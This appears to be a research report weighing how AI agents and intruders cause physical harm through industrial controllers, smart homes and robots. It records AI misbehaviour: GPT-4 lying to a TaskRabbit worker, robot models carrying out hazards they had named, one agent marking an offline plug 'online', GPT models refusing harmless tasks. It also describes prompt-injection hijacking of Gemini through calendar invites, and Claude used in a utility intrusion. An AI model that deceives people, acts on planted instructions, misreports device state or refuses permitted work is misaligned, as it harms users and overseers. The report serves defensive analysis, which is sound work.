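An organisation that finds a software route to a pump may only have the budget to either close the route or fit a float switch. Past incidents give some idea of how much each measure matters. Intruders have been getting into industrial control systems for more than 25 years, and the public often knows what happened to the equipment.

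### From Maroochy to Triton

In early 2000, a man who had helped install the sewage control system in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a laptop and a radio to send commands to its pumping stations. About 800,000 litres of raw sewage spilled into parks, waterways and the grounds of a hotel. The equipment did not block his commands because they were ordinary ones it was built to accept. The spills continued for about two months, until police caught him. An inventory of pumps and controllers would have missed the most important entry, a contractor's former employee who still had working equipment.

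Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, reached the controllers of gas centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant and changed the speed of the motors while operators saw normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a US research group, estimated that about 1,000 centrifuges broke, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them and continued enrichment. The control network had no internet connection, so the worm probably arrived on a removable drive. An inventory of routes to the controllers would have had to include drives and contractors' laptops, as well as cables, to show that one.

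In December 2015, intruders at three Ukrainian electricity companies used the operators' control software to open circuit breakers. About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours, until crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand. An inventory of reachable actuators would have shown that someone could operate the breakers from a computer on the office network.

A year later, malware opened breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv, and part of the city lost power for about an hour. Staff again restored power by hand. The malware also included a component for disabling protective relays, which disconnect faulty equipment. That component failed, but if it had worked, switching the power back on could have damaged equipment. An inventory would need a separate entry for the relays and their network connections, because they determine whether a blackout also damages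 the grid.

In 2017, the Triton intruders reached the safety system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and tried to reprogram it. The safety controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, so the physical result was lost production. Fail-safe design and a mistake by the intruders limited the harm. Without that mistake, the plant might have kept running with a safety system that no longer worked. An inventory could have shown that the safety controllers shared a network connection with ordinary computers and that the controllers' key switches were set to allow reprogramming.

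### Oldsmar, Lviv and a Norwegian dam

In February 2021, an operator at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, saw the pointer move across the screen and raise the set point for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical that controls acidity, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. The operator immediately changed it back, and the water was unaffected. Officials said treated water took more than a day to reach homes and other checks would have detected the change. An inventory would have shown a remote-access program with a shared password on the operator's computer.

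Officials first described the event as a hack. In 2023, the former city manager said that an employee had probably caused it by accident, and the FBI said it could not confirm that anyone had broken in. If the city manager is right, Oldsmar was not an attack, but it is more useful for an audit of agents because someone with legitimate access sent a value 111 times too high, and an agent could make the same kind of mistake. A controller that refused any value above a few hundred would have blocked the change whether it came from an employee, an intruder or an agent.

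The operator in Oldsmar corrected the set point in seconds, but restoring heating in Lviv, Ukraine, took nearly two days after attackers sent commands to a district heating company's controllers in January 2024. More than 600 apartment buildings lost heat in freezing weather. A cut-out against overheating could not have helped. The harm depended mainly on how quickly staff could get the controllers working again. An inventory would have shown that the controllers were reachable through a router connected to the internet.

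The Norwegian case was much milder because the equipment was small. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, for about four hours, releasing an extra 500 litres of water a second. The riverbed could carry about 20,000 litres a second, so the extra flow used only 2.5% of its capacity and caused no damage. Norway's security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. An inventory would have shown that the control panel was reachable from the internet and protected only by a weak password. If it had also listed the valve's maximum flow beside the river's capacity, an auditor could have seen that opening the valve was unlikely to cause a flood.

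### Poland in 2025

In August 2025, Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said the authorities had stopped an attack that could have cut off the water in a large city. He did not name the city, so the public can't tell how close the intruders came to any equipment or whether a physical safeguard would have stopped them.

Much more is known about the attacks on Polish energy sites that December. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, a national computer emergency team, describes two of them. On 29 December, during snowstorms, attackers disabled control equipment at 30 or more wind and solar farms that grid companies used to monitor and command the sites remotely. The companies lost contact with the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating because they did not depend on the link. The attackers had enough access that they might have interrupted generation,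 but analysts calculated that the grid would have stayed stable even without all 30 sites. An inventory would have shown remote logins that needed only a password, and devices that still had their factory passwords.

On the same day, the same attackers tried to erase data at a plant that heats the homes of nearly half a million customers. Security software blocked the attempt, and nothing physical changed. Suspicious activity in the plant's network went back to March, and some of it concerned industrial systems. Investigating those early signs would probably have helped more than a list of equipment.

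In August 2026, CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) revealed an attack on a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. The attackers stopped a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water. Operators responded quickly enough to keep the heat on. The attackers got in through a private mobile network, separate from the public internet. Its settings let any device on it contact any other, and CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland. An inventory that recorded the connection only as "private" would have looked reassuring, so the entry also needs to list what else is on the network.

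### Controllers in the United States, 2026

Attackers can interrupt a water supply without operating a pump. In late July 2026, intruders changed the passwords and network addresses of controllers at US water utilities, locking out their operators. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported loss of pressure and flooding. CISA (2026) added that some utilities had told residents to boil their water and some had to run equipment by hand for a sustained period.

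In Braham, Minnesota, a city of about 1,700 people, the attack shut down the well and the treatment plant. Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported in *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* that the city was left with only the water in its tower. The city asked residents to use less water for a few hours. The tower normally holds about two days' supply, according to ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls*, and staff restarted the plant from a backup in 90 minutes. In Plymouth, a much larger city, intruders had changed controllers at two water towers and 14 sewage pumping stations. Staff disconnected the controllers and worked by hand, with no effect on water levels or quality.

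The FBI and EPA found that the harm at each utility depended partly on whether the controller ran equipment or only monitored it, and on whether staff could switch to manual operation. An inventory could record both facts, but it would also need to record how the controller was connected, which was often through a mobile modem. CISA warned that operators, vendors or contractors may have installed these modems without documenting them, and that even utilities with mature security should check for them.

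On 4 August, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Iran Cyberattacks Against Minnesota Water Systems* that there seemed to be "no real damage". That may be true of machinery, but a boil-water notice is a physical harm to the people who receive it. CSIS's *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question* credits manual overrides and backup water with preventing severe effects such as flooding and contamination. However, the FBI had already received reports of flooding, so these measures cannot have worked everywhere.

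A separate set of attacks comes closer to showing how software access could defeat a protection. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (FBI, CISA, NSA, EPA, DOE, CNMF and Treasury, 2026) describes attackers who changed the programs in industrial controllers, disabling shutdown and alarm logic. A process could then become unsafe without operators knowing. At one site, the altered program preserved the equipment's normal functions but overrode the instructions that kept it within safe limits. The agencies report operational disruption and financial loss in a few cases but don't say what happened to the equipment. An inventory that listed "automatic shutdown" as a protection would have been incomplete unless it also recorded that the shutdown was part of a program someone could change remotely. A float switch wired directly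 to the pump's power supply has no program for attackers to change.

### Two cases involving AI

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker used commercial AI models to break into several Mexican government organisations and the water utility that serves Monterrey. The security company Gambit Security recovered more than 350 files from the campaign, most of them AI-written scripts, and Dragos, another security company, studied them. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to process the collected data.

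The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial systems and was not looking for them. In January, while surveying the utility's office network, Claude found a server that linked the office to industrial equipment. Without being asked, it recognised the server's purpose and rated it a valuable target. It reached a login page, but the password blocked every attempt to get in. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker entered the OT network, and nothing physical changed. The useful entry in an inventory would have been that server, which the utility could have found and isolated long before the attack.

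The Monterrey attack never got far enough to test physical protections, so it provides no evidence about them. It does weaken the idea that industrial equipment is safe because ordinary intruders won't recognise it. Dragos concluded that the models saved the attacker time but added no new technique for attacking industrial systems. In *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, similarly considers such attacks neither autonomous nor highly sophisticated so far, but expects AI to increase the number of people who can attempt them.

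The other warning came in August 2026. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against industrial controllers in the United States. Unlike the Monterrey attacker, they had reached controllers and could read and write data. The agencies judged that the attackers were learning about the equipment and preparing to disrupt it later. The advisory lists possible results, including equipment damage and safety incidents, but does not report that any occurred. Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs* refers to active attacks in its headline, but its text also describes mainly reconnaissance and testing.

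Physical protections may have limited the harm in these cases, or the attackers may not yet have tried to cause damage. The agencies recommend first making an inventory of the controllers, their software versions and any connection from an untrusted network. They add that owners who depend on outside contractors may not realise their controllers are exposed.

Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) quotes Benny Czarny, head of the security company OPSWAT, who thinks the main lesson is to remove the path to critical systems, whether or not attackers use AI. Most of the advisory's measures support his view, since taking a controller off the internet, for example, works as well against a script written by a person as against an AI-driven attack.

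In both cases, a human attacker chose to break in and used AI to help. Neither case included an agent changing a physical process at a working site, though agents have moved equipment in Booz Allen's laboratory, as Townsend reported.

### The cases compared

The table leaves out the Polish city's water supply and the altered safety programs in the US, because too little is public about what physically happened.

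| Case | What the attacker reached | What physically changed | What limited the harm | What an inventory would have shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy, 2000 | Sewage pumping stations | 800,000 litres spilled | Arrest after two months | Ex-contractor's radio access |
| Stuxnet, found in 2010 | Centrifuge controllers | About 1,000 centrifuges broke | Replacement machines | Removable drives |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Breakers at three companies | Blackout of up to six hours | Crews closed breakers by hand | Remote access from the office network |
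| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Breakers at one substation | Blackout of about an hour | Manual switching; failed attack on relays | Relays' network connections |
| Triton, 2017 | Safety system | Plant shut down | Fail-safe design; attackers' error | Safety system on a shared network |
| Oldsmar, 2021 (possibly an accident) | Chemical set point | Nothing | Operator reversed it | Shared remote login |
| Lviv, 2024 | Heating controllers | 600 buildings lost heat | Staff restored service | Internet-facing router |
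| Norwegian dam, 2025 | Water valve | Extra flow for four hours | Large river channel | Public control panel |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Remote-control equipment | Control devices failed; generation continued | Generation didn't need the link | Factory passwords |
| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | Office and server network | Nothing | Security software | Little of use |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Turbine and water treatment | Both stopped; heat stayed on | Operators' quick response | Other devices on a private network |
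| US water utilities, July 2026 | Pump and tank controllers | Some pressure loss and flooding | Stored water; manual operation | Undocumented modems |
| Monterrey, 2026 (AI-assisted) | Login page | Nothing | Password | Server linking office and plant |
| Scripts in August 2026 advisory (AI-generated) | Controllers | Nothing reported | Unknown | Exposed controllers |

Attackers changed an industrial process in nine of the 14 cases. Only Stuxnet is known to have destroyed production machinery on a large scale, and its makers designed it for one plant. Most of the other attacks caused interruptions that lasted hours or days. Judging by these cases, software access can easily interrupt a service, but causing lasting damage usually takes more knowledge of the equipment, more preparation, or both.

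People limited the harm more often than physical protections did. In six cases, their actions mattered most: they reversed a command, switched to manual control or restored the equipment. Fixed physical limits were decisive in Norway and helped in Braham, where the tower gave the staff more time. A site with fewer trained staff might have suffered much more harm from the same attack, and few practitioners in the SANS survey were sure their sites could run manually for long.

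This comparison probably underrates fixed protections, because an attack they stop is much less likely to become public than one that causes a blackout. If a relief valve opens and the process carries on, the operator may record a maintenance fault and nobody outside the plant will hear about it.

These cases most clearly support keeping an inventory. In nearly all of them, the owner already knew about the pump or breaker, and the useful entry was a connection or a login. A complete list of actuators without those connections would have given very little warning. The Norwegian dam is the exception, because its physical details were enough to rule out serious harm.

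### Incidents that nobody reports

The public often learns of an incident long after it happens, if at all. Poland disclosed the attack on its smaller heat plant more than seven months later. In the UK, a newspaper reported on 22 August 2026 that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a power plant for four days in July. The government said the outage posed no risk to the wider energy system, according to Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *Iran-Linked Hackers Blamed for Cyberattack That Shut Down UK Power Plant*. SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* infers from the delay that the plant was small and that the authorities wanted little publicity. An outage at a small plant is easier to keep quiet than a blackout in a large city.

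Some governments also keep individual reports confidential. Kurrant's *Minnesota Water Utilities Hit By Coordinated Cyberattack Statewide* explains that state law prevented officials from naming the affected utilities. The state counted more than 30 systems with confirmed malicious activity, whether or not the water supply was affected, but only four cities had disclosed what happened. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the other systems resembled Braham or Plymouth.

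The totals for the July attacks are hard to compare. The FBI and EPA had reports from utilities in at least seven states by 30 July, while CSIS later reported 12 states and 100 municipalities. Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) reproduces a CSIS count of public reports, with 36 attacks in Minnesota and nine in Michigan. Minnesota may have had the most attacks, or it may just have reported more of them than other states.

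Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks* notes that federal agencies gave no number until CISA said it knew of more than 100 internet-exposed systems that attackers had targeted. SC Media's headline, *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*, calls these systems utilities. The number of utilities could be much smaller, since Plymouth alone had changed controllers at 16 sites. The count also leaves out other industries. OPB's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front* (2026) quotes an expert who knew of victims outside the water sector, where operators often use the same technology.

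### Human attackers and AI agents

People carried out every attack in the table, and people's aims affect how much damage they do. CSIS argues that the July attacks on US water were meant mainly to frighten the public. Attackers can do that by locking staff out of a controller, without understanding the plant. The mild physical effects may therefore reflect the attackers' aims and be weak evidence of how well the equipment would have withstood a more dangerous command. CSIS also warns that Iranian attackers exaggerate their successes, so their own statements are poor evidence too.

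Unlike these attackers, an organisation's own agent is not normally trying to cause harm, but it may already have a working login and permission to change the set point. It could also make a mistake every day for months, whereas an intruder may lose access after the first alarm. The closest cases are Maroochy, where someone familiar with the system sent ordinary commands, and Oldsmar, if an employee caused it. Two cases are too few to estimate how often an agent's mistakes would cause damage.

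Agents may also be more persistent than earlier automated attacks. The attack on the Polish wind and solar farms appears to have been partly automated, and when it failed on one device, it did not continue to later devices in the same part of the network. The agents in Booz Allen's laboratory tried other approaches when something blocked them. Protections that worked against a fixed script might be less effective against an agent, although a relief valve should work equally well against both.

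### Who investigates the incidents

Security companies investigate many industrial incidents because they have the staff and their customers give them access. Like Booz Allen, they also sell protection, so their reports call for the same caution. Dragos promotes its full Monterrey study, *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, by emphasising what the AI did "without being asked". In its more restrained technical account, Dragos criticises hype about autonomous attacks and says it has not observed that level of capability in real attacks. This restraint makes the account more credible, since a company selling industrial security would gain more from exaggerating.

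Dragos, which sells monitoring, argues that prevention alone is becoming less effective and that utilities need monitoring too. This advice deserves more caution. Prevention worked at the last step in Monterrey, where a login page kept the attacker out of the industrial system. But the attacker had already broken into the office network, and earlier detection could have ended the attack there. The case supports spending on both but doesn't show which would prevent more harm for the same money.

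Industry groups use the same incidents to argue for new policy. The IT Nerd describes a November 2026 report by the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition, which cites government warnings about AI-generated scripts and makes 18 recommendations, including better funding for operators with few resources. The coalition's members include security vendors, who would benefit from that funding. The funding recommendation may still be sensible, since small water utilities often can't afford security staff, but the incidents alone don't show how much these utilities should spend or on what.

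### Evidence that would settle the question

The most useful missing number is the share of intrusions into control systems that cause a physical change. The US has more than 150,000 water and wastewater systems, according to OPB, so if CISA's 100 or so targets were separate systems, attackers targeted fewer than one in a thousand that July. It would help more to know how many of those 100 lost pressure, flooded or kept running normally, and which protections explain the different outcomes. Regulators could collect these facts confidentially and publish only the totals.

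Auditors need records of the unsafe commands an organisation's own agents have issued, including those that did no harm. Each record should show whether the software refused the command, the controller limited it, a cut-out acted or a person noticed. If 300 independent unsafe commands caused no damage, an auditor could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 100 such commands would cause damage under the same conditions (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Few sites would collect that many records quickly, so most would have to pool records from similar equipment. A damage rate calculated from office thermostats and fuel tanks together would be precise but a poor estimate for either type of equipment.

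An experiment could separate the effects of permissions and physical protections more directly. Researchers could start with a small tank of water, a pump and a float switch. They would give the same agent the same filling jobs under four conditions, with broad or narrow permissions and with or without a separate high-level cut-out. The jobs would include misleading readings and conflicting instructions so that some unsafe commands occurred, and researchers would use the tank's actual level to measure how often it overflowed. If narrow permissions prevented most overflows even without the cut-out, software access would matter a great deal. If the cut-out prevented nearly all overflows whatever the agent's permissions, an organisation with that kind of tank could reasonably pay for the cut-out first.

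## Do permitted connections stay within their intended use? Evidence from home devices and robots

Narrow permissions would keep that tank safe only if the agent used the permissions it still had as intended. Home devices are a good test of this because people deliberately connect them to assistants, and any permission list would include the connection.

Suppose an AI assistant turns on the boiler in an empty flat. The assistant may have misunderstood its owner (a mistaken agent). A stranger may have planted instructions in something the assistant read (a hijacked agent). Or someone with access to the account may have spitefully told it to run the boiler all week (a harmful user request). The boiler receives the same command in each case, but a safeguard against one cause may not prevent another.

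### How one account comes to cover a whole home

Like the thermostat, a connected boiler usually takes commands from the maker's cloud service, where the owner has an account. To add an assistant, the owner signs in to that account from the assistant's app and approves the link. The company that runs the assistant then holds a token for the boiler.

Google's assistant, Gemini, works through Google Home, an app that brings together devices from many makers. According to Google, once a user connects the two, Gemini can control the same homes and devices as the user's Google Home account, including any the user adds later. An audit that found only lamps in January could therefore be out of date by March if the owner had added a heater. In *Gemini for Home*, Google told device makers that products already on its platform would get the new conversational control with no extra work, although it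 urged them to start testing immediately.

Google sets some limits. For example, Gemini cannot unlock a door and sends the user to the Google Home app. Google also warns that home controls are "for convenience only" and that people should not rely on Gemini where a device's failure to start or stop could injure someone. A heater in a sick person's bedroom would fall under that warning, but the connection would still include it if it was in the account.

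### Hijacked agents: the Gemini study

In August 2025, Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed in *Invitation Is All You Need!* that a stranger could misuse such a connection through prompt injection, which is text that makes an agent follow someone else's instructions. They planted instructions in calendar invitations, and after the user asked about upcoming meetings, Gemini opened the windows, turned on the boiler and controlled the lights. The researchers used only their own accounts. Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes the demonstration in a Tel Aviv apartment.

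Gemini had permission to read the calendar and operate the windows, and it did both, so a list of its permissions would have been accurate. But anyone who could send a calendar invitation had what Miller and Shapiro call authority over the windows, without having permission to operate them.

Nassi and colleagues rated 14 attacks, most of them on data and privacy, by combining the likelihood of each with its worst impact. They rated opening the windows as critical, and the attacks on the boiler and lights as high. The windows got the top rating because someone could photograph the resident through them. The risk of burglary alone would have put them one step lower on the impact scale. The boiler and lights had the same safety rating, although a boiler left on in an empty flat could do more harm than a lamp, so an auditor of physical effects would need a finer scale. The likelihood score reflects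 how much skill, equipment and time an attack needs, so a "critical" rating does not measure how often the attack worked.

The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google added confirmation requests for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links, and classifiers that look for planted instructions. It told the researchers it had tested these defences internally and deployed them to all users before the study came out. The researchers had filmed the techniques working on released products, though Google called them "theoretical" in its statement.

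Nassi and colleagues also estimated the risk that would remain with a full set of defences. They rated it medium for the windows and low for the boiler and lights. These ratings depend on a likelihood score of 1.17 out of 3, just under the upper limit of 1.2 for "unlikely". One more point on a single factor, such as the skill required, would return the windows to high risk. The scores are based on the researchers' judgement of how hard an attack would be, and they did not repeat the attacks with the defences in place.

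Google says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) that indirect prompt injection is not the kind of problem "you 'solve' and move on". It reports that attacks on Gemini now succeed less often but gives no rates. At the time of the study, Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* reported that such attacks were "exceedingly rare". They may have been rare because few people had tried them.

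### How often hijacking works in tests

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from CAISI, the NIST centre that evaluates AI models, describes hijacking tests in simulated offices. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet got an ordinary task, such as handling email, and came across planted instructions while doing it. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the planted task. The best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then designed new attacks for that particular model, and the best of these succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks also raised the average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25.

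Newer models resist the old attacks much better. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used a later test with simulated email, calendars and documents. None of 31 publicly available attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run). When an automated system kept adapting its attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them better than other open-weight models but less well than the closed American ones. In an earlier comparison, NIST found that agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow planted instructions as those using leading US models.

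*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, in 41 scenarios that included home automation. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants hijacked every model at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. These rates are a poor estimate for a current assistant that controls a heater, because the models date from 2025 and the rates combine home automation with shopping, coding and other work.

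The rules also made the competition unlike a real home. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, advantages a stranger usually would not have. But most attacks counted only if the agent's final answer gave no sign of them. Hiding an attack in this way matters less for physical actions, because a resident who was home would notice the shutters rising whatever the assistant wrote.

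### Mistaken agents in the home

Early tests of agents' mistakes used no real devices. In ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues published in 2023, a language model invented a plausible reply whenever an agent called a tool, so the researchers could test dangerous tools without building them. Another model then judged whether the agent had caused harm. The 144 test cases mostly involved ordinary requests that left out something important. Even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of cases, and human reviewers considered 68.8% of the identified failures realistic. Those agents are long out of date, and a simulated device, such as a heater, may not behave like a real one.

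Later benchmarks simulate the home. *SMH-Bench* (2026) classifies the errors that four models made while operating simulated devices. Leaving a condition out of an automation accounted for 22% of GPT-5.4's errors but 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Claude's most common error, at 40%, was leaving a required value out of a command. A device would probably reject an incomplete command, but an automation missing its condition could run a heater on a hot day. Two models with the same number of errors could therefore cause different amounts of physical harm.

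An agent can also mislead itself about what a device is doing. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) tested agents that managed a home through a power cut. Several dealt with non-critical devices before critical ones. Some relied on their own earlier reports without checking the devices' history. One model changed an unavailable plug's status to "online" and later took that status as proof that the plug was working. An auditor who checked only the home's control screen, instead of a separate power meter, would have made the same mistake.

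*HomeLoop* (2026) points out that an agent tested with only networked devices can read a device's report but cannot go and look for the cause. Most robot tests, meanwhile, include no networked devices. *HomeLoop* combines the two kinds of test and moves simulated time forward with every action, so a hazard can get worse while the agent is busy elsewhere. This matters for heaters and taps, where the harm often depends on how long they stay on.

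### Robots and hidden hazards

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested six recent models on ordinary instructions in scenes with a hidden hazard. In one scene, the robot has to clear a knife off a chopping board, but the only free space is a child's toy box. The study presented each of 11 tasks in six ways, from a written question about what a robot should do to direct control of a simulated robot arm. In every trial, the model had the information it needed to spot the hazard. A trial counted as unsafe if the model carried out the hazardous action at any point.

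The unsafe rate rose from 14% in chat to 47% with the simulated arm. Three open-weight models accounted for the whole increase. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 2% to 80%, Kimi K3 from 12% to 80%, and Qwen3.8-27B from 42% to 90%. The two GPT-6 models stayed at or below 10% throughout, and Claude Fable 5.2 varied between 11% and 31% with no clear trend. A company that tested DeepSeek's model only in chat would have concluded that it was about as safe as the GPT models.

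In 73% of unsafe trials, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead. DeepSeek's model, for example, recognised that pouring bleach into hydrochloric acid would release chlorine gas and decided to mention this in its final report, but it still poured the bleach. Better cameras or labels would not have prevented this, because the model had already identified the hazard.

Alt also ran versions of ten tasks in which the model could do the job safely, for instance by putting the knife on a clear strip of worktop. The table shows what each model did when it controlled a robot in the simulator or through text descriptions of the scene.

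| Model | Unsafe action | Safe completion | Declined or asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 42% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 16% | 84% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 3% | 53% | 44% |

The GPT models avoided harm largely by not completing tasks. They also left 20% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished, compared with 9% to 12% for the other models, although some of these failures followed a movement the arm could not make. An owner whose assistant keeps refusing to empty a glass of water may switch to a less cautious one, so a test that reports only unsafe actions can make a model look better than it would be in use.

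### Harmful requests

Older robot benchmarks mostly tested whether an agent would refuse a dangerous instruction, and the agents did badly. In one of them, SafeAgentBench, the most cautious of eight agents rejected only 10% of openly hazardous tasks, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026). *AGENTSAFE* (2025) has 8,100 instructions that could harm people, the surroundings or the robot. It scores perception, planning and action separately, which can show where an agent went wrong. *SafeMind* (2025) covers both risky instructions and risky surroundings, so its overall score mixes harmful requests with mistakes.

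Much more capable models still have the problem. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven models from 2026 on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster. The models refused 73% of requests for written instructions, but only 19% of requests when they directed a simulated arm's gripper. When six of the models directed a real robot's gripper, they refused 18% of 612 trials. When three of them controlled the angles of the robot's joints instead, they refused 41% of 252 trials. A newer model was not necessarily better, since GPT-6 Sol refused 76% of the written requests while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused all of them. Neither refused any of their 201 trials on the real robot.

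These figures count refusals, not injuries or damage, and a model that agreed to a task did not always complete it. Only one instruction, to stab a doll, was openly harmful. The other four also test whether the model notices a danger that the user has missed, since someone might ask a robot to put a "black brick" in water without realising that it was a power bank. The models often failed to notice such dangers. In 174 trials on the real robot, a model went along with putting a can of compressed air on a burner, and none of the transcripts mentioned pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models cited these dangers in writing.

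The two robot studies disagree about closed models. Every model that Sun and colleagues tested refused less often when it controlled a robot, while the closed models in Alt's study were about as safe with the arm as in chat. The difference may come from the scoring, since Alt counted hazardous actions and Sun and colleagues counted refusals. Alt's models could also look up what was in a container, whereas most of Sun and colleagues' robot trials relied on camera images. One study had only 11 tasks and the other had five, so neither percentage would transfer to a product. Both studies still give a company good reason to test a model with the equipment it will control, because its answers in chat can be misleading.

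### Did confirmation prompts and device limits help?

A confirmation prompt should work best against hijacking, because an owner who asked about meetings would be surprised at being asked to confirm opening the window. Google uses such prompts for certain actions, and its *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) gives deleting a calendar event as an example. The paper does not report how often people approve a prompt without reading it. A prompt is nearly useless when the user makes a harmful request, because the same person can approve it.

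Whether human approval prevents a mistake depends on whether the person understands the danger. When a model in Alt's study declined a hazardous task, a scripted operator told it to go ahead, without mentioning the hazard. Models then complied in 10% of these cases in chat and 22% when controlling a robot, usually after the first reassurance. With robot control, Claude Fable 5.2 acted on the original instruction in only 2 of 220 trials but complied after reassurance in 54 more. The GPT models never complied after declining. Alt suggests that an override should require the operator to acknowledge the specific hazard. For example, "Put the knife in the toy box?" would be a more useful prompt than "Continue?" Anthropic found signs of human involvement in most of the tool calls it sampled, but a person who approves an action may know less about its dangers than the model does.

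Models also seem to check for danger mainly at the start of a task. Sun and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 safety refusals on the real robot came partway through a task, and in 11 of those, the clue had been visible in the first camera image. Software that checked each command before the robot carried it out might catch more dangers.

A device limit can work whatever the cause of a harmful action, as long as it covers that action. Gemini's inability to unlock doors would not stop a burglar from climbing through a window it had opened. Limits can also be too restrictive. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) used Home Assistant, a home-automation program whose interface for language models restricts an agent to devices the owner has exposed. The researchers found this too narrow and wrote their own tools, which gave the agent a privileged user's access but only the functions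 they had chosen. They argue that this reduces the harm from invented commands and prompt injection. However, they tested it without any critical devices, and none of the studies here compared the same agent with and without a device limit, so the case for limits rests mainly on the engineering.

### What would settle the question for deployed products

A useful test would run the assistant people actually use, in a home with real devices, and count wrong physical changes. Testers would run ordinary requests, hijacking attempts and harmful requests separately, with each safeguard on and off, and count the harmless requests that the safeguards blocked. They should report results for each type of device, because CAISI found that an average can hide large differences between tasks. Gavish describes how Google already does part of this, simulating attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with and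 without each defence. Running the same comparison for Google Home and publishing the rates would answer much of the question about hijacking.

A laboratory could not measure rare mistakes this way. Google says its home platform has more than 750 million devices. If an assistant sent one command a day to a tenth of them, an error rate of one in a million would mean 75 wrong actions a day. Testers would need to run about three million commands without an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in a million.

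Only the companies that run these services handle that many commands. They could count how often someone reverses an assistant's command within a minute or two, and check a sample to see how many of those commands were wrong. This would miss a boiler that comes on in an empty flat, so they would also need to look for commands that matched no user request. To do that, they would have to keep the user's request, the assistant's command and the device's response in one record, even when the assistant and the device come from different companies.

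## Can people hired by AI agents be included in an inventory?

If an agent can pay people, its possible physical effects are as varied as human work, from bleeding a radiator to repainting the office.

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, argue that the question is now what agents can pay a human to do, as well as what they can do themselves. If they are right, no list of actuators can be complete. Companies that arrange such work stress the customer's control. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* describes verified profiles, proof of completion, and payment that the customer releases only after approving the work. An auditor could use the records these steps leave.

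The two views are compatible, though neither was about inventories. Nobody can list in advance everything a hired person might do, but records can show what an agent asked for and who paid. Mehta and Deshkumar also want platforms to adopt stricter rules.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The best-known early case is from 2023, when the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, was testing GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. ARC had the model ask a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for small jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, the model falsely replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker did the job.

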